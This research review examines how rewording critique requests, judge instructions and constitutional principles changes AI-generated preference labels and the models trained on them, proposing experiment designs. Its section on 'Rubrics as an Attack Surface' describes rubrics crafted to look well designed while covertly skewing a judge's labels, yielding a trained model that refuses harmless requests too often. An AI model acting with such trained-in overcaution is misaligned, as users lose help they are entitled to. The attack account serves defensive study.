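Given the same permission to keep a draft, Qwen kept 79% of its drafts and Mistral kept about 1%. Some of this difference must come from the quality of the drafts, since each model judged its own. But a developer who adds an option to find no fault can't assume that the critic will use it.

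The training itself favoured revision. Bell and colleagues selected their first examples so that two-thirds ended in REVISE. In the reinforcement learning that followed, one part of the reward was positive when a judge preferred the revision to the draft and negative when the judge considered it worse. Keeping the draft scored zero here, even when the draft needed no changes. If a revision wins with probability w and loses with probability l, and the penalty for losing is no larger than the reward for winning, the expected reward for revising is at least w − l. Ignoring a small penalty for length, a model whose revisions win more often than they lose should therefore revise nearly everything. However, the prompts were meant to conflict with the principles, so a high revision rate may have been appropriate.

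To check whether the trained models revised better or only more often, the researchers looked at prompts where both the trained and the merely prompted version of a model had revised. For Tulu, the judge preferred the trained version's answer on 82.9% of these 289 prompts, counting draws as half. On the other 201 prompts, where at least one version had kept its draft, the figure calculated from the published counts is 92.8%. The contrast was greater for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. Its trained version won 84.5% of all comparisons but only 58.6% of those where both versions had revised, which is not clearly different from an even split.

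By the judge's standard, the prompted models often kept drafts that they should have revised. That standard may slightly favor the trained models, whose final answers were about twice as long on average. In a check with human annotators, the judge preferred the trained version in 91.3% of comparisons, while the majority of annotators preferred it in 85.3%. None of the reported comparisons removes only the KEEP option from the prompt, so the effect of the option itself is still unknown.

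### A small experiment on the request alone

A search for experiments that randomise the wording of a critique request, with the principle held fixed, found none, though one may exist. A fairly small study could fill most of the gap. It would start with 300 responses that people have already labelled, of which 100 are clearly harmful, 100 borderline and 100 harmless. One model would critique every response under three requests:

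- "Identify how this response is harmful."
- "Identify how this response is harmful, or say that it is not harmful."
- "Say whether this response is harmful and, if so, how."

Two critiques per request make 1,800 critiques, each with one revision. The same revision request would follow every critique, for example "Rewrite the response to remove any harm that the critique identified. If it identified none, repeat the response unchanged." Without the second sentence, the model would have to rewrite even responses in which the critic had found no harm, which could hide the effect.

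The two main outcomes are the share of harmful responses that the revision repairs and the share of harmless ones that it spoils by removing correct information or refusing to answer. Coders would score both without knowing which critique request preceded the revision. The second request is again included to separate the effect of permission to find no fault from the effect of phrasing.

A hundred harmless responses are enough to detect only a large difference between two critique requests. Suppose each response is critiqued once under each request, and 25 are spoiled only under the first and 5 only under the second. The difference is 20 points, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 30. If 15% of the responses were spoiled under just one of the requests and the difference was only 5 points, the study would need about 460 harmless responses for an 80% chance of detecting it.

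Two additions would show how the wording takes effect. In the first, the model revises every response without a critique, which measures the effect of the revision request alone. In the second, the model repeats the revisions with the critique request deleted from the conversation but the critique kept. If the differences between the critique requests persist, the wording worked through the critique, and if they shrink, part of the effect came directly from the request. A developer could also put the measured repair and spoilage rates into the break-even calculation above and choose a request that suits the share of harmful responses in their data.

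## How much rewording changes the labels that AI judges give

Rewording a judge's instruction typically changes a few percent of its verdicts beyond those that change when the same instruction is repeated, and considerably more when the judge rates on a scale. The best figures come from two 2026 studies, but neither measures the exact task that produces labels in Constitutional AI, which is choosing the less harmful of two responses. Bellibatlu and colleagues include choices between two responses in JudgeSense, but the judge picks the better one. Weng and colleagues study judgements of harm, but their judges assess one record at a time.

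### Ratings, verdicts and choices

JudgeSense tested 25 judges on four tasks, using items that people had already labelled. The table gives the average excess flip rate for each task, excluding results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors, which are clustered by developer.

| Task | Possible answers | Judges | Excess flip rate, in points | 95% interval |
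|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 | 11.4 to 24.8 |
| Say whether a statement is factually correct | Yes or no | 24 | 5.7 | 2.9 to 8.5 |
| Pick the better of two responses | A or B | 20 | 4.5 | 1.6 to 7.4 |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | 3.4 | 1.0 to 5.8 |

Only the first two effects clearly exceed the two-point threshold for practical importance. The other two may also exceed it, but eight developers are too few to tell.

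The third task is the closest to labelling preference pairs. If the judge in the 2022 Constitutional AI pipeline had been as sensitive as the average judge on this task, rewording the comparison question would have changed about 8,200 of its 182,831 labels, on top of those that change when the same question is asked again. The excess flip rate varied widely between judges, from zero for one DeepSeek model to 13.1 points for Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

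Coherence stands out partly because a five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low, the excess flip rate fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, which is only about 1.3 times the rate for factual accuracy. A different cutoff would have given a different figure. Most of the changed ratings had moved by one point on the scale.

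Developers who use ratings still have to deal with the higher flip rate. Qwen3 32B, from the model family used to score answers for Apertus 1.5, had an excess flip rate of 27.2 points on coherence. Apertus pairs the best and worst of 24 answers, so many one-point changes should not affect which answers it picks, but they would affect a filter with a fixed cut-off.

Having a judge choose between two answers can also hide some of the effect of rewording. Suppose a rewording lowers the judge's probability of answering A from 95% to 60%. At temperature zero, the judge will probably answer A both times, and the experiment will record agreement. But if the pipeline uses the probabilities as labels, the change will appear in the training data.

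### Rewording a safety policy

Weng and colleagues tested four small, inexpensive judges and one larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each judge applied the original safety policy, the three kinds of equivalent rewrite (new syntax, synonyms and a moved exception), and the strict and lenient versions.

| Judge | Repeat baseline | Excess flips, equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, most disruptive kind | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient |
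|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% (exception) | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% (exception) | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% (exception) | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% (syntax) | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 0.0% (syntax) | 59.0% |

The equivalent rewrites had a statistically significant average effect on Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. GPT-5.4 mini changed about 8% of its verdicts under these rewrites, but it changed almost as many when it saw the same policy again. GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts under the rewrites than it did when the same policy was repeated.

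The two OpenAI judges may be somewhat more sensitive to rewording than these figures suggest. If the researchers counted flips against the majority label from three repeats, the excess could be up to about three points too low for judges this noisy.

Weng and colleagues also repeated the experiment in three ways. They collected the verdicts again at a later date, tried records from a third benchmark, and wrote a second safety policy with a different structure. The average excess flip rates for the equivalent rewrites are below.

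| Judge | Main experiment | Later repeat | Third benchmark | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.1% | 1.9% | −0.9% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The 16 figures average 2.9%, which is a better guide than the highest of them. Gemini's 7.6% did not recur. In the later repeat, its excess flip rate for new syntax fell from 10.4% to 2.1%, perhaps because Google had updated the model. GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive of the four judges under the original policy and the most sensitive under the second one. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge's published sensitivity will hold for a different policy.

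The effect of moving an exception is more consistent, at least for DeepSeek. It was 9.1% in the main experiment, 9.5% in the later repeat, 7.2% under the second policy and 4.1% on the third benchmark. This may be the most useful result in the study because real policies contain many exceptions.

The judges also changed their labels on mostly different records. For any two judges, both changed their label on fewer than a fifth of the records where at least one did. If the rewrites had accidentally changed the policy's meaning, the judges would probably have changed their labels on the same records more often.

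### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

Weng and colleagues' numbers for large changes of meaning contradict their claim that judges respond to meaningful changes in a policy and to meaningless rewrites "with comparable strength" and "cannot tell the two apart".

Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 31% and 66% of verdicts for each of the four small judges, after subtracting the repeat baseline. The switch had more than four times the average effect of an equivalent rewrite for Gemini, and about 50 times for GPT-5.4 mini. Even the most disruptive kind of equivalent rewrite had less than a third of the switch's effect. Of the 398 verdicts that changed when the policy became more lenient, 397 went from unsafe to safe, which is the right direction.

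The evidence supports the claim better for small changes of meaning. On average across the four small judges, weakening the policy's obligations changed 2.4% of verdicts beyond the baseline, and describing safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour changed 5.0%. The equivalent rewrites changed about 4%.

Some of these small changes may not have worked as intended, since annotators saw no difference in meaning in 30% of them. And a weaker obligation should change the labels only in borderline cases. Still, a developer who softens one verb in a policy and sees 3% of the labels change can't tell whether the judge responded to the softer obligation or just to the change in wording.

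### Agreement with human choices

Two relevant earlier studies measured how well a judge's choices match people's, not how often those choices change. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared two prompts for labelling preference pairs with Google's PaLM 2. The short prompt essentially asked which response was better, and the detailed one resembled the instructions that human annotators receive. The comparison used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task.

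The detailed prompt raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% for summaries and from 69.4% to 70.1% for harmlessness, but lowered it from 67.8% to 67.6% for helpfulness. The detailed prompt also adds criteria, so even these small differences aren't due to wording alone.

Agreement with human labels can stay nearly the same even when rewording changes many of the judge's labels. When a judge chooses between two responses, each changed label either starts or stops matching the human label, and these changes offset each other in the agreement rate. If 300 of 3,500 labels became correct and 307 became wrong, agreement would fall by only 0.2 points, although 17% of the labels had changed. Lee and colleagues wanted accurate labels, so they had little reason to count such changes.

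The other study, C3AI (Kyrychenko, Bogucka et al.), compared 185 principles. A small judge, Llama 3 8B, used each principle to choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations, making 333,000 choices in total. Two of the researchers had labelled each principle as positive if it described what a response should be like, or negative if it described what a response should avoid.

AI judges matched the human choice more often with positive principles than with negative ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. The odds of a match are the probability of a match divided by the probability of a mismatch. If judges match the human choice 55% of the time with negative principles, the odds are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55, or a probability of about 61%, which is about 6 percentage points higher. The paper describes this difference as "27% more likely", but that would mean a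 rise from 55% to about 70%.

Kyrychenko and Bogucka compare different principles that happen to be positive or negative, although their example, "most reliable" and "least unreliable", sounds like one principle reworded. Two of the worst-performing principles, at 51.3% each, concern caution about medical advice and not giving financial advice. Most conversations involve neither, so a judge following these principles will choose almost at random. Such differences in content could account for the whole 6-point gap between positive and negative principles.

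To test the framing itself, an experimenter would have to write each of the 185 principles in both forms and keep only the pairs that have the same meaning, such as "choose the less harmful response" and "choose the more harmless response."

### The scoring objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the prompt. Traditional scoring methods compare the probabilities of the answer options or look for an answer in a fixed format, so they can mark a correct answer wrong when the model expresses it in an unexpected way.

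On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read each answer and compared it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent across prompts, with the average correlation between them rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

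Hua and colleagues' results are strong evidence against many older claims about prompt sensitivity, but they have limited bearing on judges. The study reworded the prompts of the models that answered the questions and kept the judge's instruction the same for each benchmark. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out in reply, using a judge to remove one kind of sensitivity doesn't show how sensitive the judge itself is. The judge in Hua and colleagues' study was also given the correct answer, and a judge of harmlessness has nothing comparable.

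Average accuracy can stay almost constant even when the answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. 73% of the questions got the same verdict, correct or incorrect, under all 12 prompts. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 52%. These figures overstate the effect of any one rewording, because 12 prompts give a model many chances to change its answer and the study didn't measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. Such changes may be harmless in a benchmark, where only the total counts, but in a preference dataset each changed label becomes a training example.

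Weng and colleagues accept the objection and try to address it by using human-checked rewrites and subtracting the repeat baseline. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that it doesn't apply to their work, because their judges choose from a few fixed answers and a program reads the replies by strict matching. Their argument is only partly convincing, since strict matching is one of the practices that Hua and colleagues criticise. JudgeSense counts a reply that the program can't read as a disagreement, so a wording that produces more unreadable replies will seem to change more verdicts.

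This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the relevance task, where the apparent excess flip rate was 15.8 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues left this result out of the average. But on coherence, fewer than 1% of any judge's replies were unreadable, so unreadable replies can't explain the largest effect in the study.

A program can prove that two arithmetic rules are equivalent, which offers another way to answer the objection. In *Which Differences Matter?*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that calculate a score from three whole numbers, then asked models to decide, for instance, whether the score was positive. They reworded each rule so that it still translated back into exactly the same formula. Jev, a commercial decision service, still changed its answers more often when the wording changed than when the same wording was repeated.

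In separate tests on a small Qwen model, Lai and colleagues found that rewording still changed answers when they controlled for tiny numerical differences in how the computer processes a request. Arithmetic is very different from judging harm, but neither a hidden change of meaning nor a rigid scoring rule plausibly explains the changed answers on these arithmetic tasks.

### Close calls and stronger judges

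Weng and colleagues found only weak support for the expectation that rewording matters most in borderline cases. For GPT-5.4 mini, the excess flip rate was 2.7% on clear records and 3.8% on ambiguous ones, whose human labels differ between the strict and lenient standards. For Claude Haiku it was 3.3% and 4.0%, and for DeepSeek it was slightly higher on the clear records. In surveys, too, people with weak opinions aren't reliably more sensitive to wording than people with strong ones.

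A record that is clear to people may still be borderline for the judge. Neither study reports a more direct test, which would be to run the original instruction many times on each record, group the records by how evenly the judge's verdicts split, and compare the effect of rewording across the groups.

Weng and colleagues also calculate that 18% to 43% of all flips happened on clear records under equivalent rewrites, and they treat these flips as failures of measurement. But if flips were spread evenly, 40% would fall into this category, because three of the five kinds of rewrite count as equivalent and, for most judges, two-thirds of the labelled records were clear. The percentages also include flips due to noise. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is 31%, even though rewording caused it no excess flips.

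The evidence on judge capability is also mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the four small judges under the main policy. In JudgeSense, the excess flip rate on coherence was 33.2 points for the old, small Llama 3.1 8B and 6.2 for the much newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. But the rate for Claude Opus 4.7, one of the most capable judges in the study, was 18.0, almost exactly the average. Claude ran at its default temperature while the others ran at zero, which may have affected the result.

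Larger Qwen3 models weren't much steadier than smaller ones. Their excess flip rates on factual accuracy were 6.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 4.2 for the 14-billion and 4.4 for the 32-billion. On relevance, the rates were 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6. Newer models weren't always steadier either. Llama 4 Scout had the highest average excess flip rate of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks.

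These comparisons don't separate the effect of capability from that of training, and most of the judges are small or mid-sized. Developers often choose such models for labelling because they are cheap, so the results are relevant to current practice, but they are weaker evidence about the strongest models. JudgeSense includes no OpenAI judge, and Weng and colleagues tested only one large model.

### Whether flips run in one direction

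Bellibatlu and colleagues report how often verdicts differ but not in which direction, so their results don't show the net shift. Weng and colleagues report the direction for some of their changes.

Equivalent rewrites can change a verdict in either direction. In one record, an agent republished a copyrighted public-health article on a blog. People labelled this safe under both standards, and so did DeepSeek in three runs with the original policy. When the policy used synonyms, DeepSeek answered "unsafe" because the agent hadn't verified that it was authorised to use the article. In another record, an agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms. Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" changed Claude Haiku's verdict from unsafe to safe. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a stern-sounding phrase doesn't make every judge stricter.

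GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek and Gemini gave more "safe" verdicts when the prompt described safe behaviour first. Only the GPT-5.4 mini result would remain significant after correcting for four tests. This rewording was not one of the equivalent rewrites, so the shift in verdicts isn't necessarily a mistake.

Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date, produced the clearest one-way shift in the labels. Each judge assessed 200 records.

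| Judge | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Net shift towards "unsafe", in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 16 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

For every judge except Gemini, the imbalance is larger than chance would normally produce. Weng and colleagues suggest that the judges take the official-looking details as a sign that the policy is strict, but they didn't test this. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 mini runs from about 1 to 10 points. If the estimate of 5.5 points is right, adding a version number to the policy would make a pipeline that filters similar records with this judge discard about 55 more per thousand.

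## Testing whether a wording effect reaches the trained model

A new wording can change the labels without changing the model trained on them. The changed labels may be too few to matter, or the unchanged ones may already train the model toward the same behavior. To test for an effect, a developer has to train models on the labels from each wording and compare how they behave. Models trained on identical data also behave somewhat differently, so the developer needs more than one model per wording.

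### The training run as the unit

A developer who wants to know whether "choose the less harmful response" and "choose the more harmless response" produce different assistants can have the judge label the same response pairs under each wording, then train several models on each set of labels. Every run uses the same starting model, settings and number of steps, and runs on the same labels differ only in their random seed. The seed typically determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added weights.

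The experiment should also include a second group for one of the wordings. The judge labels the pairs again with the same instruction, and the developer trains as many models on these labels as on the others. The gap between the two groups with the same wording shows how far apart groups can end up by chance. It reflects both the seeds and the judge's inconsistency, which matters because all the models in a group learn from whatever labels the judge happened to give. A gap too large for either to explain suggests a fault in the experiment, such as a software change halfway through.

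A few more runs can use labels from a deliberately strict version of the principle, as a positive control. If those models behave like the rest, either the training was too weak to produce a wording effect or the outcome measure was too insensitive to detect one.

Comparing each trained model with the untrained one is a poor substitute for comparing the groups with each other, because almost any training changes a model's behaviour. *Constitutional adapters* therefore used a control corpus, built with the same pipeline as its constitutional one and based on a fictional handbook on careful work. The handbook copies the constitution's structure and tone but contains nothing about ethics, honesty or harm. In a wording experiment, the models trained on data produced with the other wording are the control.

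Each training run counts as one observation, no matter how many test prompts the model answers. Suppose the developer trains one model per wording and gives both models 1,000 prompts. One refuses 30% of them and the other 35%, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.02. That is good evidence that the two models differ, but it can't show that the wording caused the difference, because two models trained under the same wording might also be five percentage points apart.

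The same design works for critique requests. The developer generates a set of revisions under each request and trains several models on each set.

### How far apart identical runs can be

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe what can happen without repeated runs. They fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, found almost no gain in accuracy, and built five more training corpora to fix the problem. Eventually they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any of the differences between corpora and training methods they had been trying to explain.

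The seed had no such effect on the models' reasoning language, which was Greek in all three runs. A developer therefore needs to know how much the particular behaviour being measured varies between seeds. *CaveBench* (2026) shows that this variation can differ even between parts of one test. Two runs of the same preference training scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, 35.0% and 41.5% on questions involving four events, and 14.5% each on questions involving six events.

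Variation between seeds is sometimes much smaller in other studies. *QLPO* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points over three seeds for a model's average accuracy on five benchmarks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances as high as 18.2 over five seeds on standard language tasks, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

The number of runs needed for each wording is approximately

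n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ ÷ Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed, and Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With a standard deviation of 2 points and an effect of 3, the formula gives 2 × (2.8 × 2 ÷ 3)², or about 7 runs per wording.

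| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs to detect 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 points | 63 | 7 | 3 |
| 4.4 points | 304 | 34 | 13 |

The entries of 2 are a minimum, because variation can't be estimated from a single run. The small numbers in the table are also somewhat too low, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. If the developer has to estimate it from the same runs, seven runs per wording give a power of only a little over 70%, and reaching 80% takes eight or nine.

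A pilot with three runs gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are approximately normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's figure of 4.4 points is imprecise for this reason, particularly since one low score accounts for most of it. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per configuration to detect their largest effect with 90% power, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, both more than their budget allowed.

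Pairing the runs may reduce the number needed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used five seeds and calculated the gain from DPO separately for each one. The gains varied across seeds by much less than their average size. In a wording experiment, the developer would train one model per wording with each seed, so that both see the examples in the same order, and analyse the differences between their scores. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, six pairs are enough in the example above. But the two runs may soon diverge because their labels differ, in which case pairing would not reduce the number of runs.

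### Choosing what to measure

The simplest outcome to measure is the share of test prompts on which a model does something the developer cares about, such as refusing a borderline request or adding a warning. Another is how often a judge model prefers one model's responses to another's. The judge should be a different model from the one that labelled the training data, and it should get the same instruction for every comparison. If that instruction repeats one of the two wordings under test, models trained under that wording may have an unfair advantage.

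General benchmarks can miss a large change in values. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) used critiques, revisions and DPO to align the same Mistral model separately to two constitutions. One constitution came only from people's choices between responses. The other also drew on people's reasons for their choices and on general statements of what they want from AI. The two models scored 62.1% and 62.4% on a knowledge test and 42.7% and 42.3% on a social bias test.

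The researchers then read both models' answers to 100 red-team prompts and noted the themes in them. The model with the broader constitution tried to reduce harm or redirect the user in 75% of its answers and made harmful or violent suggestions in 11%. The other model did each in 37%. The constitutions differ in content, so this difference isn't a wording effect. But a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have concluded that the choice of constitution made no difference.

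A wording experiment should also test the models on both prompts similar to the training prompts and unfamiliar ones, and report the two sets of results separately. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers typical of particular groups, such as Democrats or Republicans. They tested the models on questions that the training data had covered in different wording and on questions it hadn't covered. The models' opinions moved towards the target group's on both sets, but less on the uncovered questions.

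A developer who doesn't know in advance which behaviour will change can use a broader measure. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained three small open models to adopt 11 personas, each described in a constitution of about ten first-person statements. To see what had changed, they measured which traits a model expresses when given a choice, which they call its revealed preferences.

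The method has four steps:

1. A system prompt names two traits drawn at random from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without saying which.
2. The model answers an ordinary user's prompt.
3. A judge reads the answer and decides which trait the model chose.
4. After 25,000 such judgements, each trait gets an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess in which a larger gap between two traits means that the model chooses the higher one more often.

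Maiya and colleagues ran this test with three system prompts, which asked the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the trait that felt most like itself, or a trait at random. They suggest that developers use the results to tune a constitution's wording. Their best example compares a persona devoted to human flourishing with one based on love for all living beings. Both constitutions made the models less inclined towards traits such as arrogance. With the flourishing constitution, the models put more emphasis on ethics and less on sycophancy, while with the loving one they favoured gentleness and contemplation. The measure can therefore distinguish two broadly similar constitutions, though these differ far more than two equivalent wordings would.

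Training on the loving constitution also made the three models more alike, raising the average rank correlation between their trait scores from 0.44 to 0.87. The model that judged the traits had also written the preferred training responses, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on model judges may introduce bias and circularity.

In a wording experiment, the developer would calculate the trait scores for every trained model. Scores for single traits are noisy because each trait appears in only about 330 of the 25,000 comparisons. Two models can differ by around 50 Elo points on a trait through sampling alone. With 150 traits, about seven or eight would also be expected to pass a test at the 5% level by chance, even if the wording had no effect. The developer should choose a few traits to test beforehand or compare whole trait rankings.

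The developer calculates the correlation between the rankings of every two models. If the wording matters, models trained under the same wording should have more similar rankings than models trained under different ones. Shuffling the models between the groups shows how often chance would produce a difference at least as large. With three models per wording, the six models can be split into two equal groups in only ten ways, so the p-value can't fall below 10%. With four per wording, the eight models can be split in 35 ways, and the p-value can be as low as 3%.

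A test that uses only a few values can detect only strong agreement. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared trained models' priorities among 16 values with those in their constitution. Two of its training methods gave better agreement than the rest, but no single method differed significantly from chance. A rank correlation across 16 values has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, while across 150 values it has to exceed only about 0.16.

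### Changing only the principles

In an early experiment that changed only the principles, Kundu and colleagues (2023) compared a constitution of trait-specific principles with one of general principles about the good of humanity. They trained reward models for both on the same questions and pairs of responses, and concluded that any difference in performance "must come entirely from the constitutions". But they trained only one reward model of each size per constitution, so some of the difference could have come from chance variation in training.

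The two reward models differed most on statements in which an AI insists on having its own identity. On these, the reward model based on the general principles scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. The difference reflects what the principles cover, so it would not be surprising to see it again across many repeated runs.

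On these traits, the principles about humanity appeared to work only in the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters. Performance jumped between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. A wording experiment on a small model may therefore produce a different result from one on the model the developer intends to release.

Kundu and colleagues also say they chose the exact statements about humanity "somewhat arbitrarily" and left tuning the principles to future work. Two of their nine statements, "less existentially risky for the human race" and "less risky for humanity in the long run", express nearly the same criterion. The pipeline drew one of the nine at random for each comparison, so the study can't show whether training with one of those two instead of the other would have produced a different model.

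### Models trained on labels from altered rubrics

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that changing a judge's rubric can affect a trained model. They had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 response pairs from each dataset twice, once under the original rubric and once under an altered one. They then trained one model on each set of labels with DPO. Both models answered 1,000 new prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 chose the better answer to each.

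The models trained on labels from the altered rubrics won 40.2% of the comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. If changing the rubric had made no difference, they should have won about half. All were 8-billion-parameter Llama models, trained and tested on the kind of data where labels from the altered rubrics differed from human choices.

Ding and colleagues selected the altered rubrics because they shifted the judge's choices in this way, so the figures show the upper range of the effect of editing a rubric. The altered rubrics also weight qualities differently from the originals, so they are not equivalent wordings. The original helpfulness rubric lists depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider, whereas the altered one penalises context that the user didn't ask for.

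In one example of the effect on harmlessness, a user asks, "Do you cheat when playing games?" One response says no and explains why cheating is unfair to other players, while the other just says no. People preferred the response with the explanation, and so did the judge under the original rubric. Under the altered rubric, which emphasises avoiding engagement with a harmful premise, the judge chose the bare denial. A model trained on such labels refused harmless requests too often.

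A reader would probably not have noticed anything wrong with the altered rubrics. In blind comparisons, two AI evaluators consistently rated them as better designed than the originals, and human judges also favoured them. On a separate benchmark dataset, the judge agreed with human labels about as often under the altered rubrics as under the originals. Yet when Ding and colleagues trained models on labels for the benchmark data, the models trained on labels from the altered rubrics still lost, winning 43.1% of comparisons for helpfulness and 33.7% for harmlessness. The rate of agreement can stay the same even when many labels change, and a model trained on the changed labels may learn whatever they have in common.

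The size of these effects is unrepresentative because of how the rubrics were selected, and uncertain because Ding and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of rubric, starting model and training data. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone puts the 40.2% between about 37% and 43%, but this interval ignores variation between seeds. The direction is more certain. They compared six separately trained pairs of Llama models, covering helpfulness and harmlessness with three choices of training data, and the model trained with the altered rubric lost every time. If seeds alone had decided the winners, all six pairs would have gone the same way about 3% of the time. Two reward models, used as additional evaluators, showed a similar pattern.

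### What ordinary edits would do

Ding and colleagues revised a rubric only to improve its agreement with people on the benchmark data. Developers often revise rubrics for this reason, so the resulting change in the judge's accuracy is a fairer guide to ordinary edits. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, with the revised rubric, agreed with human choices on other data.

| Test data | Original rubric | Ordinary revision | Change, in points | Change with the selected rubric |
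|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 61.9% | 60.4% | −1.5 | −9.5 |
| Creative writing | 59.1% | 58.2% | −0.9 | −4.6 |
| Harmlessness, RMB dataset | 82.6% | 85.0% | +2.4 | −27.9 |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF dataset | 69.8% | 65.1% | −4.7 | −7.1 |

The ordinary revisions changed accuracy by 2.4 points on average, ignoring direction, and one of them improved it. With 1,000 test pairs per dataset, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. Ding and colleagues also tested rewrites produced without feedback on the judge's performance. These lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points, but the researchers had again chosen the version that shifted the judge's choices most from up to 30 candidates, so a typical rewrite would presumably have had a smaller effect.

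Ding and colleagues report no models trained on labels from the ordinary revisions, but the effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that win rate falls in proportion to accuracy. On real-world questions, the selected rubric lowered accuracy by 9.5 points and put the trained model 9.8 points below an even split. A revision that lowers accuracy by 1.5 points would then lower win rate by about 1.5 points. The same calculation for the SafeRLHF data gives a loss of about 5.5 points. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, detecting the 1.5-point helpfulness effect would take 28 runs per rubric, and detecting the 5.5-point harmlessness effect would take 3.

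Proportionality is a strong assumption, since it is hard to tell from accuracy how many labels changed or what the changed labels had in common. Even ordinary revisions can change what a rubric means, so the effect of phrasing alone may be even smaller.

### Positive and negative principles after training

In C3AI, a judge's choices matched human choices somewhat more often with positive principles, but the models Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned seemed to show the reverse. They trained one model with 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and another with a selection of 15, each on 11,230 conversations. Both models and the baseline they started from answered 300 new prompts. A separate copy of Llama 3 8B then chose between each trained model's answer and the baseline's, applying one of the 58 principles at a time.

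Eight of the ten principles on which the first model did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive. It beat the baseline in 62.7% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62.0% on caution about medical advice, but only 25.7% on friendliness and 24.7% on putting humanity first.

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear rules about specific actions more easily than abstract ideals such as benefiting humanity. This is plausible, but their negative principles also tended to be the specific ones, so the results can't separate the effect of specificity from that of negative wording. Topic is another confound, since four of the ten best principles concern cultural sensitivity. The worst result, 23.3%, was for a negative principle about ethical sensitivity.

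The trained models may also have become milder and more guarded. A guarded answer would score well on avoiding aggression and on medical caution, and badly on friendliness, whatever the wording of those principles. One result counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that training just taught the first model to refuse more. On a test of exaggerated safety, where a lower score is better, that model scored 0.42 and the baseline 0.56.

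Chance in training is a less likely explanation for the pattern. The researchers trained only one model per constitution, but the two models' win rates were within six points of each other on each of the 20 best and worst principles. However, the same small judge scored both models, so any bias it has towards particular principles would appear in both sets of results.

Both models learned from a mixture of positive and negative principles, and the framing varied only in the questions the judge answered afterwards. The results therefore concern which principles a trained model appears to satisfy, not how framing affects training. To test that effect, an experimenter would label the data under both forms of each principle, train several models on each set of labels, and test them all with the same questions.

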